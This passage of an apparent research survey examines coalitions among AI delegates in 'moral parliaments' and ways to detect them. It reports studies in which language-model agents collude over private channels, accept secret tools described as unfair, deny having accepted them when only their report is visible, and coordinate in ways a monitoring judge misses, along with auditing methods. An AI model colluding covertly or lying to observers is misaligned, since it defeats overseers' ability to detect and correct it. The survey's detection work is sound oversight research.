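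Its weakness is that options nobody would choose can change the result. The doomsday option is worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, so neither theory's delegate would pick it. But it increases σ much more for utilitarianism, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on everything else. In the same simplified calculation, the credence needed to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory with a tiny credence might favour doomsday, in which case the option would have to stay. If delegates could propose options, one could weaken a rival by adding an option the rival abhors.

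Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, also do without bargaining. They prompt a language model to score actions from the standpoint of five families of moral theory, and the combined scores serve as rewards for a single learner. In one task, a robot has to fetch milk without waking sleeping babies. The formula that combines the scores reduces the influence of evidence that conflicts with the rest, so several similar theories could outweigh one that disagrees. The effect would resemble that of a hostile coalition, but it would come from the designer's formula, because the five evaluators can't make deals.

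### The Automated Parliament

Each delegate that Ouwerx and colleagues propose consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 according to the delegate's theory. The modifiers work in a fixed circle.

| Author of the answer | First editor | Second editor |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologist | Utilitarian | Virtue ethicist |
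| Utilitarian | Virtue ethicist | Deontologist |
| Virtue ethicist | Deontologist | Utilitarian |

The evaluators then score the three finished texts, and the one with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian changes this to shares proportional to people's stated caloric needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about those needs. The final text no longer includes the equal right to food, even though both editors did what they were assigned to do.

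The paper describes delegates that vote and believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but this procedure has neither votes nor a lottery. It ends with a weighted average of scores, which brings back the problem of putting different evaluators' scores on a common scale, since 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Any bargaining has to happen through the edits.

The generator's reward depends on its own evaluator's score. The modifier's reward rises with the edited text's score under the modifier's own theory and with its score under all the theories together, and it includes a bonus if the text has the highest total at that stage. The bonus applies only if the modifier's own evaluator gives the text a score above a threshold, so a modifier can't earn it with a text that scores well under the other theories but poorly under its own.

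This learning was only a proposal. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, by prompting them. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 questions with answers and human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each chatbot then scored 20 more answers by all three theories. The squared errors across those 60 scores totaled 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. With no examples and a single score used for all three theories, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6.

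Ouwerx and colleagues take the average improvement of 57.3% as strong evidence for evaluators that score each theory separately. But their comparison changed both the examples and the number of scores. A single score can also do well on this test. If a chatbot had given each answer the average of its three human scores, its total error would have been 2.77, lower than that of any evaluator they tried. The examples may therefore explain much of the improvement.

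### How modifiers could spare each other's clauses

In the proposed design, the utilitarian and virtue-ethics modifiers could not both gain by leaving each other's clauses alone. Each edit is rewarded based on the text right after that edit, so a modifier benefits from a partner's restraint only if it edits the same text later. The virtue-ethics modifier edits the deontologist's answer after the utilitarian modifier does, but the utilitarian modifier never edits a text after the virtue-ethics modifier, so it would get nothing back for its restraint. The other two pairs have the same problem, so at most the three modifiers could each help the next in a circle, which would exclude nobody.

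With a fourth delegate, those on opposite sides of the circle would each edit after the other on one of the answers, so they could then return favours. A designer could also create the opportunity by rewarding modifiers for how the finished answers score by their theories, a natural choice because the principal acts on a finished answer. The utilitarian, who makes the last edit to the virtue ethicist's answer, could leave its main clause in place. The virtue ethicist, who makes the last edit to the deontologist's answer, could keep what the utilitarian had added. Since the order is fixed, each would meet the same partner at the same point on every question. If a delegate tended to score better after preserving a partner's clauses, training could reinforce the habit in both without any message between them.

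Two modifiers may also keep each other's clauses without any exchange between them. Suppose the credences are 45%, 45% and 10%, and deleting a clause lowers the score of the theory it serves by 0.5. The deletion lowers the credence-weighted total by 0.225 if the theory is one of the larger two, but by 0.05 if it is the smallest. Part of a modifier's reward depends on that total, so the modifiers for the two large delegations could learn to keep each other's clauses and cut those of the small delegation. An auditor who looked only at the edits could easily mistake this for a coalition.

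Fixed evaluators would limit what a coalition could do. A modifier can't inflate the score of a partner's text, because the evaluators learn their standards in advance and take no part in the bargaining. A modifier also loses the bonus if it lets its own theory's score fall below the threshold. Comparing the scores before and after each edit would show how much the modifier's own theory lost with each concession.

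They would not prevent concessions that stay above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a modifier could let its own theory's score fall from 0.9 to 0.65 for a partner's sake and still qualify for the bonus. Small concessions would also be hard to detect, because the evaluator test implies a typical error of 0.22 to 0.25 per score. The human scores are inconsistent too, since two almost identical answers about keeping promises got 0.8 and 0.6 for virtue ethics. Averaging over many edits would reduce random error, but modifiers that train against fixed evaluators may find the evaluators' systematic mistakes. Ouwerx and colleagues worry about a related case, in which a deontological modifier endorses sacrificing one person to save five because the other two evaluators will reward it.

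### Language models that speak for moral theories

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that measured coalitions among learned delegates of moral theories, and none that trained three or more such delegates to vote or bargain with one another.

The nearest working system is ADEPT. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used it to run two debates about who should get scarce ventilators. In each, six characters, all played by OpenAI's o3, made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot. Some spoke for moral theories, and others for roles such as an intensive-care nurse. Between the debates, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser. The same policy won by four votes to two both times, but three of the four characters who stayed changed their votes.

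Zohny calls the supporters of each option a coalition, but they only voted alike. Each panel voted once, so no delegate could return a favour. In the first debate, the consequentialist delegate favoured taking ventilators away from patients who were getting worse, and estimated that this would save six to nine more people. In the second, it opposed this after adding harms such as lost public trust to its calculation. Zohny finds the new reasoning suspiciously convenient. The change might be due to the legal adviser's arguments or to chance, since each panel debated only once. Either way, a prompted delegate may not have a stable ranking from which an auditor could work out its sincere vote. The auditor would need to record a ranking before the debate or get one from a separate evaluator.

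Delegates that share a model can also agree without any exchange between them. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 policy deliberations in which seven evaluators ranked three options according to assigned values such as security or simplicity. They all read the same debate but never saw one another's rankings. When they shared one model, an index of how far their first choices clustered on one option was 70.9% for a child-welfare question and 46.0% for a housing question. With different models, it fell to 46.1% and 22.9%. But some of the added disagreement may have come from models representing their values badly. One evaluator assigned to prioritise security often drifted into arguments about performance.

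Discussion can also shift a whole group. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that all six models tested were more willing to approve violations of moral norms after six rounds of discussion with copies of themselves than when alone. The models did not represent rival theories, but if delegates drifted in the same way, a Kantian delegate might start to vote with the utilitarian one and appear to be its ally.

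*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents with different ethical frameworks debate policy and report any remaining disagreement. An objection counts as conceded if nobody answers it, and a proposal survives only if the debate resolves the arguments against it. Two agents could therefore help each other just by not objecting to each other's proposals, but the paper does not measure whether any do.

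Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested three voters, but they represented groups with assigned payoffs, not moral theories. GPT-4.1 played 12 games, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

In 60 later games with a Qwen model, where any representative could veto the offer, the votes closely followed the payoffs. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and each voted no whenever an offer would have lost its group points. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, but the representative that chose the offer proposed one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. A third delegate can therefore do badly because of which plans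 are put to a vote, even if every delegate votes sincerely.

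## Language-model agents that vote, ally and use private channels

No study of moral delegates has yet measured coalitions, so the nearest evidence comes from language models that vote or work together without representing a moral theory. Some draft rules, some divide up jobs, and some play games in which they bluff or vote one another out. The implications for a moral parliament depend mostly on whether the agents could exchange messages and whether anyone had suggested that they ally.

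### Voting on one another's rules

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) sets up a small legislature of language models. Each session starts with a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision caused by a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The agent whose rule wins gets 10 points, and agents that tie get 5 each. Agents can see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores, but they have no private channel and are assigned no political views.

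Hota and Jokinen tested ten open-weight models in two kinds of group. A same-model group had five copies of one model and debated each of four dilemmas once. A mixed group had one agent from each of the ten models and debated each dilemma six times.

| Measure | What it counts | Same-model groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-voting | How often an agent votes for its own rule | up to 0.87 (Llama 2) | 0.03 to 0.44 |
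| Reciprocity | How often an agent votes for someone who voted for it in the last round | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Bloc switching | How often an agent joins or leaves the winning side between rounds | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Vote changes | How often an agent's vote differs from its last one | 0.43 | 0.72 |

They conclude that mixing models makes agents less insular and less inclined to return favours. But the mixed groups were twice as large as the same-model groups. An agent voting at random would return a vote 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten, so group size accounts for part of the gap in reciprocity. Group size also fully explains their finding that same-model groups have denser networks of votes (0.25 of all possible links, compared with 0.11). If n agents cast one vote each, they fill n of the n(n − 1) possible links, which is 1/4 for five agents and 1/9 for ten,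 however they vote.

Same-model groups still returned votes more than twice as often as expected by chance. Some of this could be an artefact, because the published definition of reciprocity does not exclude self-votes. If the calculation included them, an agent that voted for itself in every round would count as returning its own vote each time.

The scoring rule also makes self-voting hard to interpret. If all five agents vote for themselves, they tie and get 5 points each, 25 in total, while a round with a single winner awards only 10. No agent can do better by voting for someone else, since that would make the other agent win. Two allies who took turns voting for each other's rules would average 5 points each, the same as if everyone voted for themselves. Agents therefore have little reason to form the kind of lasting pair that would worry the designer of a moral parliament.

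"Winning bloc" is also a loose term here, since it covers everyone who voted for the winning rule in that round, including agents that simply thought it was the best one. The agents have no assigned ranking of the proposals, so nobody can tell which votes were sincere. An agent may return a vote as a favour or because the other agent wrote a better rule. Some models evidently wrote more persuasive rules, since DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds and Llama 3 won only one. *NomicLaw* shows that language models readily vote for one another's proposals, and that copies of one model may reciprocate more, but it doesn't show them trading votes.

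### A private channel between two agents

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) studies what happens when two members of a team can also talk in private. In one of its simulated workplaces, each agent acts for a software engineer, and the agents divide up a list of tasks. Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. They discuss the tasks for several rounds, and then each agent claims one task or none. The team earns points for completing tasks, with more for important ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims.

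The main experiment compares teams that have only a public channel with otherwise identical teams in which two randomly chosen agents also share a private one. The prompt contains no hint of collusion and describes both channels in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models, each on the same ten random seeds with and without the private channel.

They measure who benefits by using regret. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it actually got. Then

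coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition's members.

Suppose the two agents with the private channel have regrets of 0 and 2, and the other four have an average regret of 4. The pair's average regret is 1, so the coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. On average, the pair came closer to their best available choices than the others did. This measure can miss harm because each agent's regret is calculated with everyone else's choices held fixed. An agent that chooses the best remaining task has no regret, even if the pair has already claimed every task that suited it.

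For a second measure, another language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agents' messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The score is the average over three versions of the question.

With the private channel and ordinary instructions, coalition advantage rose in 57.89% of models, while the judge's score rose by at least one point in only 10.53%. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden collusion, in which agents favour each other without saying so. This would matter for a moral parliament because reading the delegates' messages would not reveal the coalition.

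But these percentages represent only 11 and 2 of the 19 models. If the private channel had no effect, and each model's coalition advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least 11 models about 32% of the time. The two percentages also use different thresholds, since the first counts any rise and the second counts only large ones.

The paper's significance tests suggest that the private channel changed what the agents wrote but had no detectable effect on who benefited, which is nearly the opposite of hidden collusion. Across the 19 models, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25), while the judge's score rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71, p < 0.0001). In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues describe the collusion as mainly a matter of communication.

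Even the change in the messages may reflect ordinary cooperation. In one published example, an agent privately tells its partner that it will take a task that suits it and suggests that the partner choose a different one to avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point needn't indicate anything worse. The judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did, but people who read such messages face the same ambiguity.

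Nakamura and colleagues add that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. Two agents that can exchange more information should make better choices, and so have less regret, even if both act only in the team's interest. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone else could read would help separate the two effects.

One model does show a change in its actions. Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini on 50 seeds instead of ten, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. However, they chose this model because it had shown a large rise in the first experiment, and the 50 seeds seem to include the original ten, so the true effect is probably smaller. They present the result as exploratory.

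The agents in these tasks also make only one decision. A pair can agree to divide the best tasks, but neither agent can return a favour later or punish a partner that breaks the agreement. The setup therefore lacks the conditions that could sustain vote trading in a standing parliament.

### Agents told to collude

In a second set of runs, Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents that they were in a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. Coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The judge's score also rose by at least one point in 15 models. Most of the models can therefore collude when instructed to, and the judge usually detects it.

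Some agents planned collusion in their messages but then made choices that didn't help the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". With Kimi K2, they checked whether the plans had failed because other agents had already taken the best tasks. Letting the colluders choose first made little difference, and they didn't take the better options available to them. A plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward increased coalition advantage more than prompts that encouraged deception.

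An auditor who read only the messages in these runs would have reported a coalition, although the coalition achieved little. Across the 19 models, the correlation between how collusive a model's messages looked and how much it gained was weakly negative and not statistically significant, with or without the instruction to collude.

In another test, closer to trading favours, the colluders tried three ways of persuading the rest of the team. One of these, the "reciprocity trade", presented the colluders' preferred outcome as a favour that deserved something in return. It lowered their average regret in only three of nine combinations of model and communication network, and it sometimes backfired because both colluders went after the same task. Each average comes from only five seeds, so the result is rough, but it suggests that language models don't automatically gain from talking about reciprocity.

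The colluders' success depended a good deal on their roles. In a simulated hospital system, most agents schedule patients for a single department, while one, the resource provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without visibly harming the overall result. Coalitions that included the provisioner had a normalised regret of 0.02 to 0.08, and the system performed about as well as it did without collusion. Coalitions of departments alone had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32 under the same instruction, because they had fewer ways to help themselves.

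The comparable positions in a moral parliament are those that control which motions reach a vote or who edits a proposal last. A partner in such a position could be worth more than its votes, and could help its ally while the parliament's overall results still looked normal.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

In *Colosseum*, the experimenters gave two agents a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would accept one when they were free to refuse. Their main setting is Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game. A player puts down one to three cards and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge comes closer to elimination. The second setting is Cleanup, in which players collect apples but must also keep a shared river clean so that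 more apples grow.

Before play, an agent is offered a secret tool, either a private channel or a strategic hint that only it and a partner will see. The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it chooses a partner, and the tool becomes active only if the partner also accepts.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest models accepted all 500 offers of each tool. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. GPT-4.1 often wrote that the tool was unfair but worth accepting because it would help to win.

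Accepting the secret hint didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined. Because these explicit alliances needed both sides to agree, only 3% of them took effect.

The wording of the offer made a large difference. The table shows how often some of the models accepted the private channel.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Not attributed to the game's designer | Ethical concerns raised |
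|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both models that refused the private channel when the offer called it unfair often accepted it when the offer didn't mention unfairness. They accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools with similar wording at most 37% of the time, so neutral wording alone doesn't explain the result. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses a tool described as unfair may still accept the same tool without that description. Someone who wanted two delegates to collude would have no reason to call the arrangement unfair.

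The term "voluntary collusion" may overstate what the acceptances show, though. In the standard offer, the tool comes from the game's designer, and some models may have treated it as part of the game. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero. The prompts also told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hint only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the private channel. A moral delegate told to do as well as possible for its theory would be under similar pressure.

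Four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) accepted every neutral offer of a private channel when the prompt didn't mention an observer. When the offer described the channel as unfair, the two GPT models accepted it 6% and 10% of the time, Sonnet 5 never accepted it, and Opus 5 always did.

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked these models to report publicly whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 cases involving collusive tools, the model denied accepting the tool even though its acceptance was on record. Nearly all of these denials came when the model was told in the prompt that the observer would see only the public report. Opus 5 never lied in this test. Sonnet 5 always lied when only its report was visible, and it often denied accepting fair tools as well.

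Small models used a private channel effectively once they had one. In Liar's Bar, 73.7% of private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. The allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. Their bluffing changed much less, so most of the gain probably came from bluffs that a partner would otherwise have challenged.

This closely resembles an exchange of votes. Each agent refrains from something it would normally do in return for the same restraint from its partner, and the other players lose as a result. But the agents struck the bargain by exchanging messages, as the sellers in the simulated auctions did. Agents given the secret hint didn't need to negotiate, because the hint included an instruction to spare their partner. Neither version shows whether two agents would learn to spare each other without communicating.

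### Voting someone out

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that agents can start to vote in groups without being invited to ally. In their Exclusion game, agents vote each round to remove one member, which takes about two thirds of the votes. In a nine-agent game, removal initially takes six votes, and the whole group succeeds if it shrinks to three members within 20 rounds. Agents get no individual reward for surviving. Each round, an agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice.

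The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models, such as Qwen and Gemma. Del Giudice and colleagues varied only what the agents could see about one another's family. They used votes and messages to find groups of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and measured how closely those groups matched the families. On their scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the averages for games in which every family had the same number of agents.

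| What the agents saw | Groups compared with | 9 agents | 12 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No family names | True families | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled family names | Displayed names | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The agents didn't form groups by model family when they saw no names. When they saw family names, they grouped by those names, even false ones. Replacing the names with colours such as teal and coral had the same effect, so the models' reputations can't explain it. Each configuration had 50 runs, and the pattern held in a second game where the agents had to elect a leader. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of same-model and mixed groups in *NomicLaw*, because the groups compared here differed only in what the agents were told.

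In the Exclusion game, showing true family names reduced the chance of success by 11% with nine agents and by 39% with twelve. Deadlock is a likely reason, because a family of three that votes as a bloc is still three votes short of removing anyone. Favouring their own label made the agents lose more often, so it doesn't look like an exchange that each side kept up because it benefited.

The labels may have given agents an easy way to choose whom to vote with when nothing else distinguished the candidates. The Exclusion game gave them an added reason to vote by label, because the number of survivors equalled the size of the smallest family, so one family could make up the whole surviving group. The leadership election had no such feature, and voting there followed the labels less closely.

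Each delegate in a moral parliament has something like a label, because it represents a named theory. Two delegates described as consequentialist might adopt each other's votes more often than their theories' rankings justify, and an auditor could mistake this for genuine agreement. This is an extrapolation, and moral delegates would have actual reasons to prefer one motion to another, which might outweigh the labels. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents science questions with correct answers, voting still followed the labels, but usually less closely than in the Exclusion game.

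Nobody had told the agents to form factions, but they had an approved way to send messages. Agents may also find an unapproved one. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched OpenAI agents had organised themselves on a shared message board, as the evaluator METR found in August 2026.

### When forming a coalition is the task

In other simulations, researchers tell agents to form a coalition and study how they do it. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) recreated the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on the manifestos of three parties, so that each would argue for its party's positions instead of staying neutral. Each agent could also look up passages from its party's manifesto. A fourth agent, the formateur, drafted an agreement and revised it over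 four rounds. It used the same fine-tuned model as the largest party, N-VA, but with instructions to act as a neutral broker.

Van Mulders and colleagues traced each clause of the final agreements back to the manifestos. A party got three points for a clause that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for a clause that combined several parties' proposals. Averaged over three simulations of 22 policy topics, N-VA had 40.0% of the influence measured this way, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. Their shares of the coalition's seats were 50.0%, 27.1% and 22.9%.

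These agents resemble moral delegates more than any others in this section, since training had given each a distinct point of view. Comparing influence with seats is also relevant to a moral parliament, where influence is supposed to follow credence. The two smaller parties had more influence than their seats would suggest, which could result from helping each other or from a general tendency to compromise. The influence score also gives equal weight to trivial and important clauses. A language model assigned the clauses to their sources without a check by human experts, and it found no source manifesto for 28.9% of them.

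More importantly, the three parties could not choose their allies, and there was no rival party in the negotiations to exclude. *Digital Pantheon* can show how trained delegates might work out an open agreement, but not whether they would form an undisclosed one. It does give another example of the power an agent can get from its position. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's voting power.

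*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes two games, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players need allies to win. These games can measure how well a model builds alliances when the rules call for them, but not how often it would build them in a parliament where each delegate is expected to deal openly with all the others.

### How much of this is tacit

None of these experiments clearly shows tacit coordination. *NomicLaw* comes closest in its design, because the agents had no private channel and nobody suggested an alliance. But the agents explained their votes in public, and in same-model groups Llama 3 named the agent it was voting for 76% of the time. Announcing support this way is communication, even if the agent never proposes a deal.

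The Exclusion game gives the clearest evidence of agents voting together without being asked to. In the published version, the agents sent one another messages in every round, though they could in principle have coordinated by following the visible labels alone. Running the game without messages would show whether they do.

The effects in *Colosseum* and the bargains in Liar's Bar depended on a private channel. In *Colosseum*, the channel alone had no reliable effect on the agents' actions. Coalition advantage rose in more models than chance would easily explain only when the agents were also told to collude. The powerful coalitions in the hospital simulation were following instructions too. The allies in Liar's Bar were invited rather than told to collude, and they worked out the details themselves.

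None of these experiments gave agents their own rankings of motions and then let them vote repeatedly without communicating. The representatives in Ali's bargaining experiment had assigned payoffs, but they voted no whenever an offer would make their group lose points. The allies in Liar's Bar gave up challenges for a partner's sake, but only after promising to do so or receiving a hint to do so.

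## Detecting an undisclosed coalition

The designer of a moral parliament knows which theory each delegate represents, so a separate evaluator can score the options by that theory and predict the delegate's sincere vote. By contrast, a competition authority that suspects two firms of colluding has trouble working out what they would otherwise have charged, because it doesn't know their costs. The designer can also copy the parliament, change one vote and run it again, which nobody can do with a market.

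The search for a coalition then has four steps. The auditor records every vote that differs from the delegate's sincere vote, tests whether two delegates' departures are correlated, works out who gains, and intervenes to see how the delegates respond. These methods come from research on legislatures and markets. The worked example below uses invented numbers.

### Recording departures from sincere votes

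Delegate A's vote for an option counts as a possible favour to delegate B only if A's theory opposes that option and B's theory supports it. If A votes against its own theory without helping any particular delegate, it has more likely made a mistake. The auditor should also note how much was at stake for each theory and whether a disclosed deal covers the vote.

The evaluator should score the options before the debate and again after reading it. If a delegate changes its vote because another delegate made a good argument, the evaluator's second score should usually move the same way.

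Evaluators make mistakes, especially when two options are close. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the chatbots' errors in the tests by Ouwerx and colleagues. An evaluator will then rank two options in the wrong order about 18% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.3, but less than 2% of the time if they differ by 0.7. It is therefore safer to count only departures where the gap is large.

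But ignoring small gaps would hide the favours that require the least sacrifice from a delegate. In Kira's parliament, No Pork had no preference between linguine and lentils. A delegate that always breaks such ties in the same partner's favour gives that partner extra influence without voting insincerely. The auditor should list near-ties separately and check whether any delegate keeps breaking them in the same partner's favour.

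### Testing whether departures go together

Suppose the three-delegate parliament sits 100 times, and in every session A and B each have a bill that the other's theory opposes. Each delegate votes for the other's bill 30 times.

| | B supports A's bill | B opposes A's bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supports B's bill | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A opposes B's bill | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

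If the favours had nothing to do with each other, we would expect both delegates to do a favour in 9 of the 100 sessions (100 × 0.3 × 0.3), with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 70/99), or about 2.1. The observed 24 is about seven standard deviations above 9, and the probability of getting 24 or more such sessions by chance is about three in a trillion.

This rules out coincidence but not a common cause. Suppose both delegates are more willing to do favours when little is at stake, and all their favours fall in the same 40 low-stakes sessions. Within those 40, independent favours would coincide 30 × 30/40 = 22.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so 24 overlaps would be unremarkable. The auditor therefore has to compare similar sessions, or estimate each delegate's probability of departing in each session and simulate many parliaments in which the delegates depart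 independently with those probabilities.

### Delayed favours, many pairs and repeated checks

A same-session test fails if the chamber considers A's bills in odd-numbered sessions and B's in even-numbered ones. The two delegates could repay every favour, yet no session would contain favours from both. The auditor needs a lagged test, which counts how often a favour from B follows one from A by one session, two sessions, and so on.

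Lagged counts can mislead if similar motions come in batches, because each delegate's departures then come in runs. The auditor can allow for this by sliding B's whole record forward by a random number of sessions, recounting, and repeating many times. This keeps the runs intact but breaks any link between the two records.

If the delay varies, testing at any single lag will miss some repayments. A running balance of favours given and returned may work better. If A and B each did 30 favours at random times over 100 sessions, the balance would typically reach a maximum of about five away from zero. If they repaid each other promptly, it would stay much closer to zero.

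Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. A parliament with 20 delegations has 190 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten innocent ones. If the auditor also tries 21 lags for each pair, from ten sessions earlier to ten later, that makes 3,990 tests and about 200 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For two delegates with 30 favours each, 13 shared sessions would be enough evidence if the auditor tested only that pair. The threshold rises to 17 with 190 pairs and to about 19 with all the lags, both still below the 24 shared sessions in the example.

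Coalitions can also have more than two members. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, count 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups among n agents, which is 11 for four delegates and more than a million for 20. They point out that no known test is best against every group. A test that looks for the single most suspicious moment suits rare, blatant collusion, while one that adds up evidence over time suits frequent but faint collusion.

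A standing parliament also has no natural end, and an auditor who repeats an ordinary test after every session will eventually get a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy based on betting. Suppose an unconnected B would support A's bill 30% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, each time A does B a favour, bets that B will support A's bill. The stake doubles if B does and shrinks to 4/7 if B doesn't. If the pair is innocent, the auditor breaks even on average, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the auditor keeps checking.

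If B actually returns favours 80% of the time, as in the example, the stake reaches 20 after about seven favours from A. With 190 pairs the target rises to 3,800, which takes about 19 favours. The method depends on a reliable estimate of the 30% rate for innocent pairs, because if the true rate is higher, the auditor will win bets against them too. Rose and colleagues have left testing sequential methods to future work.

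### False alarms

Similar theories cause few false alarms in this test, because delegates that sincerely agree have no departures to count.

Declared compromises also involve departures, so the auditor should leave out any vote that a recorded deal covers. In some compromises, every delegation gives up its favourite option for one that all can accept, so the departures of every pair coincide. A coalition between A and B should instead produce more coincidences between those two than either has with C.

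A coalition is harder to detect between delegates built on the same base model, because the model's errors can make both depart in the same sessions. Counting only departures that help the other delegate removes some of these cases, but not all. The auditor can compare A and B with other pairs built on the same model, or replace one delegate with a version built on a different model and see whether the pattern remains.

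A faulty evaluator can make sincere delegates look like colluders. Suppose A and B always vote sincerely, but their evaluators share a base model and misjudge both theories in the same 20 sessions out of 100. The auditor will record 20 departures by each delegate, all in the same sessions, whereas only four would coincide on average if the departures were independent. An evaluator built on a different model should give different verdicts on those 20 sessions, and the auditor can then ask a person to review them.

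### What roll-call studies of legislatures achieved

Political scientists have tried to detect vote trading from voting records without knowing anyone's true preferences. The closest precedent for the procedure here is *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016), which analysed more than 9 million votes from 40 years of the US Congress.

They estimated each legislator's political position from lopsided votes, where members have little reason to trade. Then, in votes decided by a margin of five or fewer, they picked out members who had voted yes although their position predicted no, and counted each such vote as a possible favour to the bill's sponsors. They compared how often members returned these favours with the rate in 10,000 simulations where members departed from their predicted votes at random. Their index is 0 when the two rates are equal and has a maximum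 of 1.

Average reciprocity was slight, at 0.019 in the Senate and 0.008 in the House, counting only the settings where the result was positive and statistically significant. Guerrero and Matter can't tell which of the individual exchanges they found were real trades. The possible exchanges between two partners were on average more than four years apart, so an auditor might need to consider lags that long.

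A moral parliament should allow a sharper test because an evaluator can replace the estimated positions. Under proportional chances voting, every vote changes the odds, so looking only at close votes would be a mistake.

Cohen and Malloy (2014), in *Friends in High Places*, addressed the problem of shared traits. They found that US senators who had attended the same university tended to vote alike, even after allowing for party and state. Such senators might think alike or do each other favours. To distinguish these explanations, Cohen and Malloy used the text of each bill to identify the industries it affected, and treated the bill as relevant to a senator if firms in those industries operated in the senator's state.

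A senator's votes followed those of university friends only when the friends had a stake in the bill. If shared outlook were the cause, the votes should have followed those of friends with no stake, who were freest to vote as they thought. The link was strongest when the vote was close, so that a favour was most valuable, and the bill was irrelevant to the senator, who therefore gave up least by granting one. For such votes, a typical increase in support among friends with a stake raised the chance of a yes vote by about 5 percentage points. Cohen and Malloy call this a "compelling circumstantial case".

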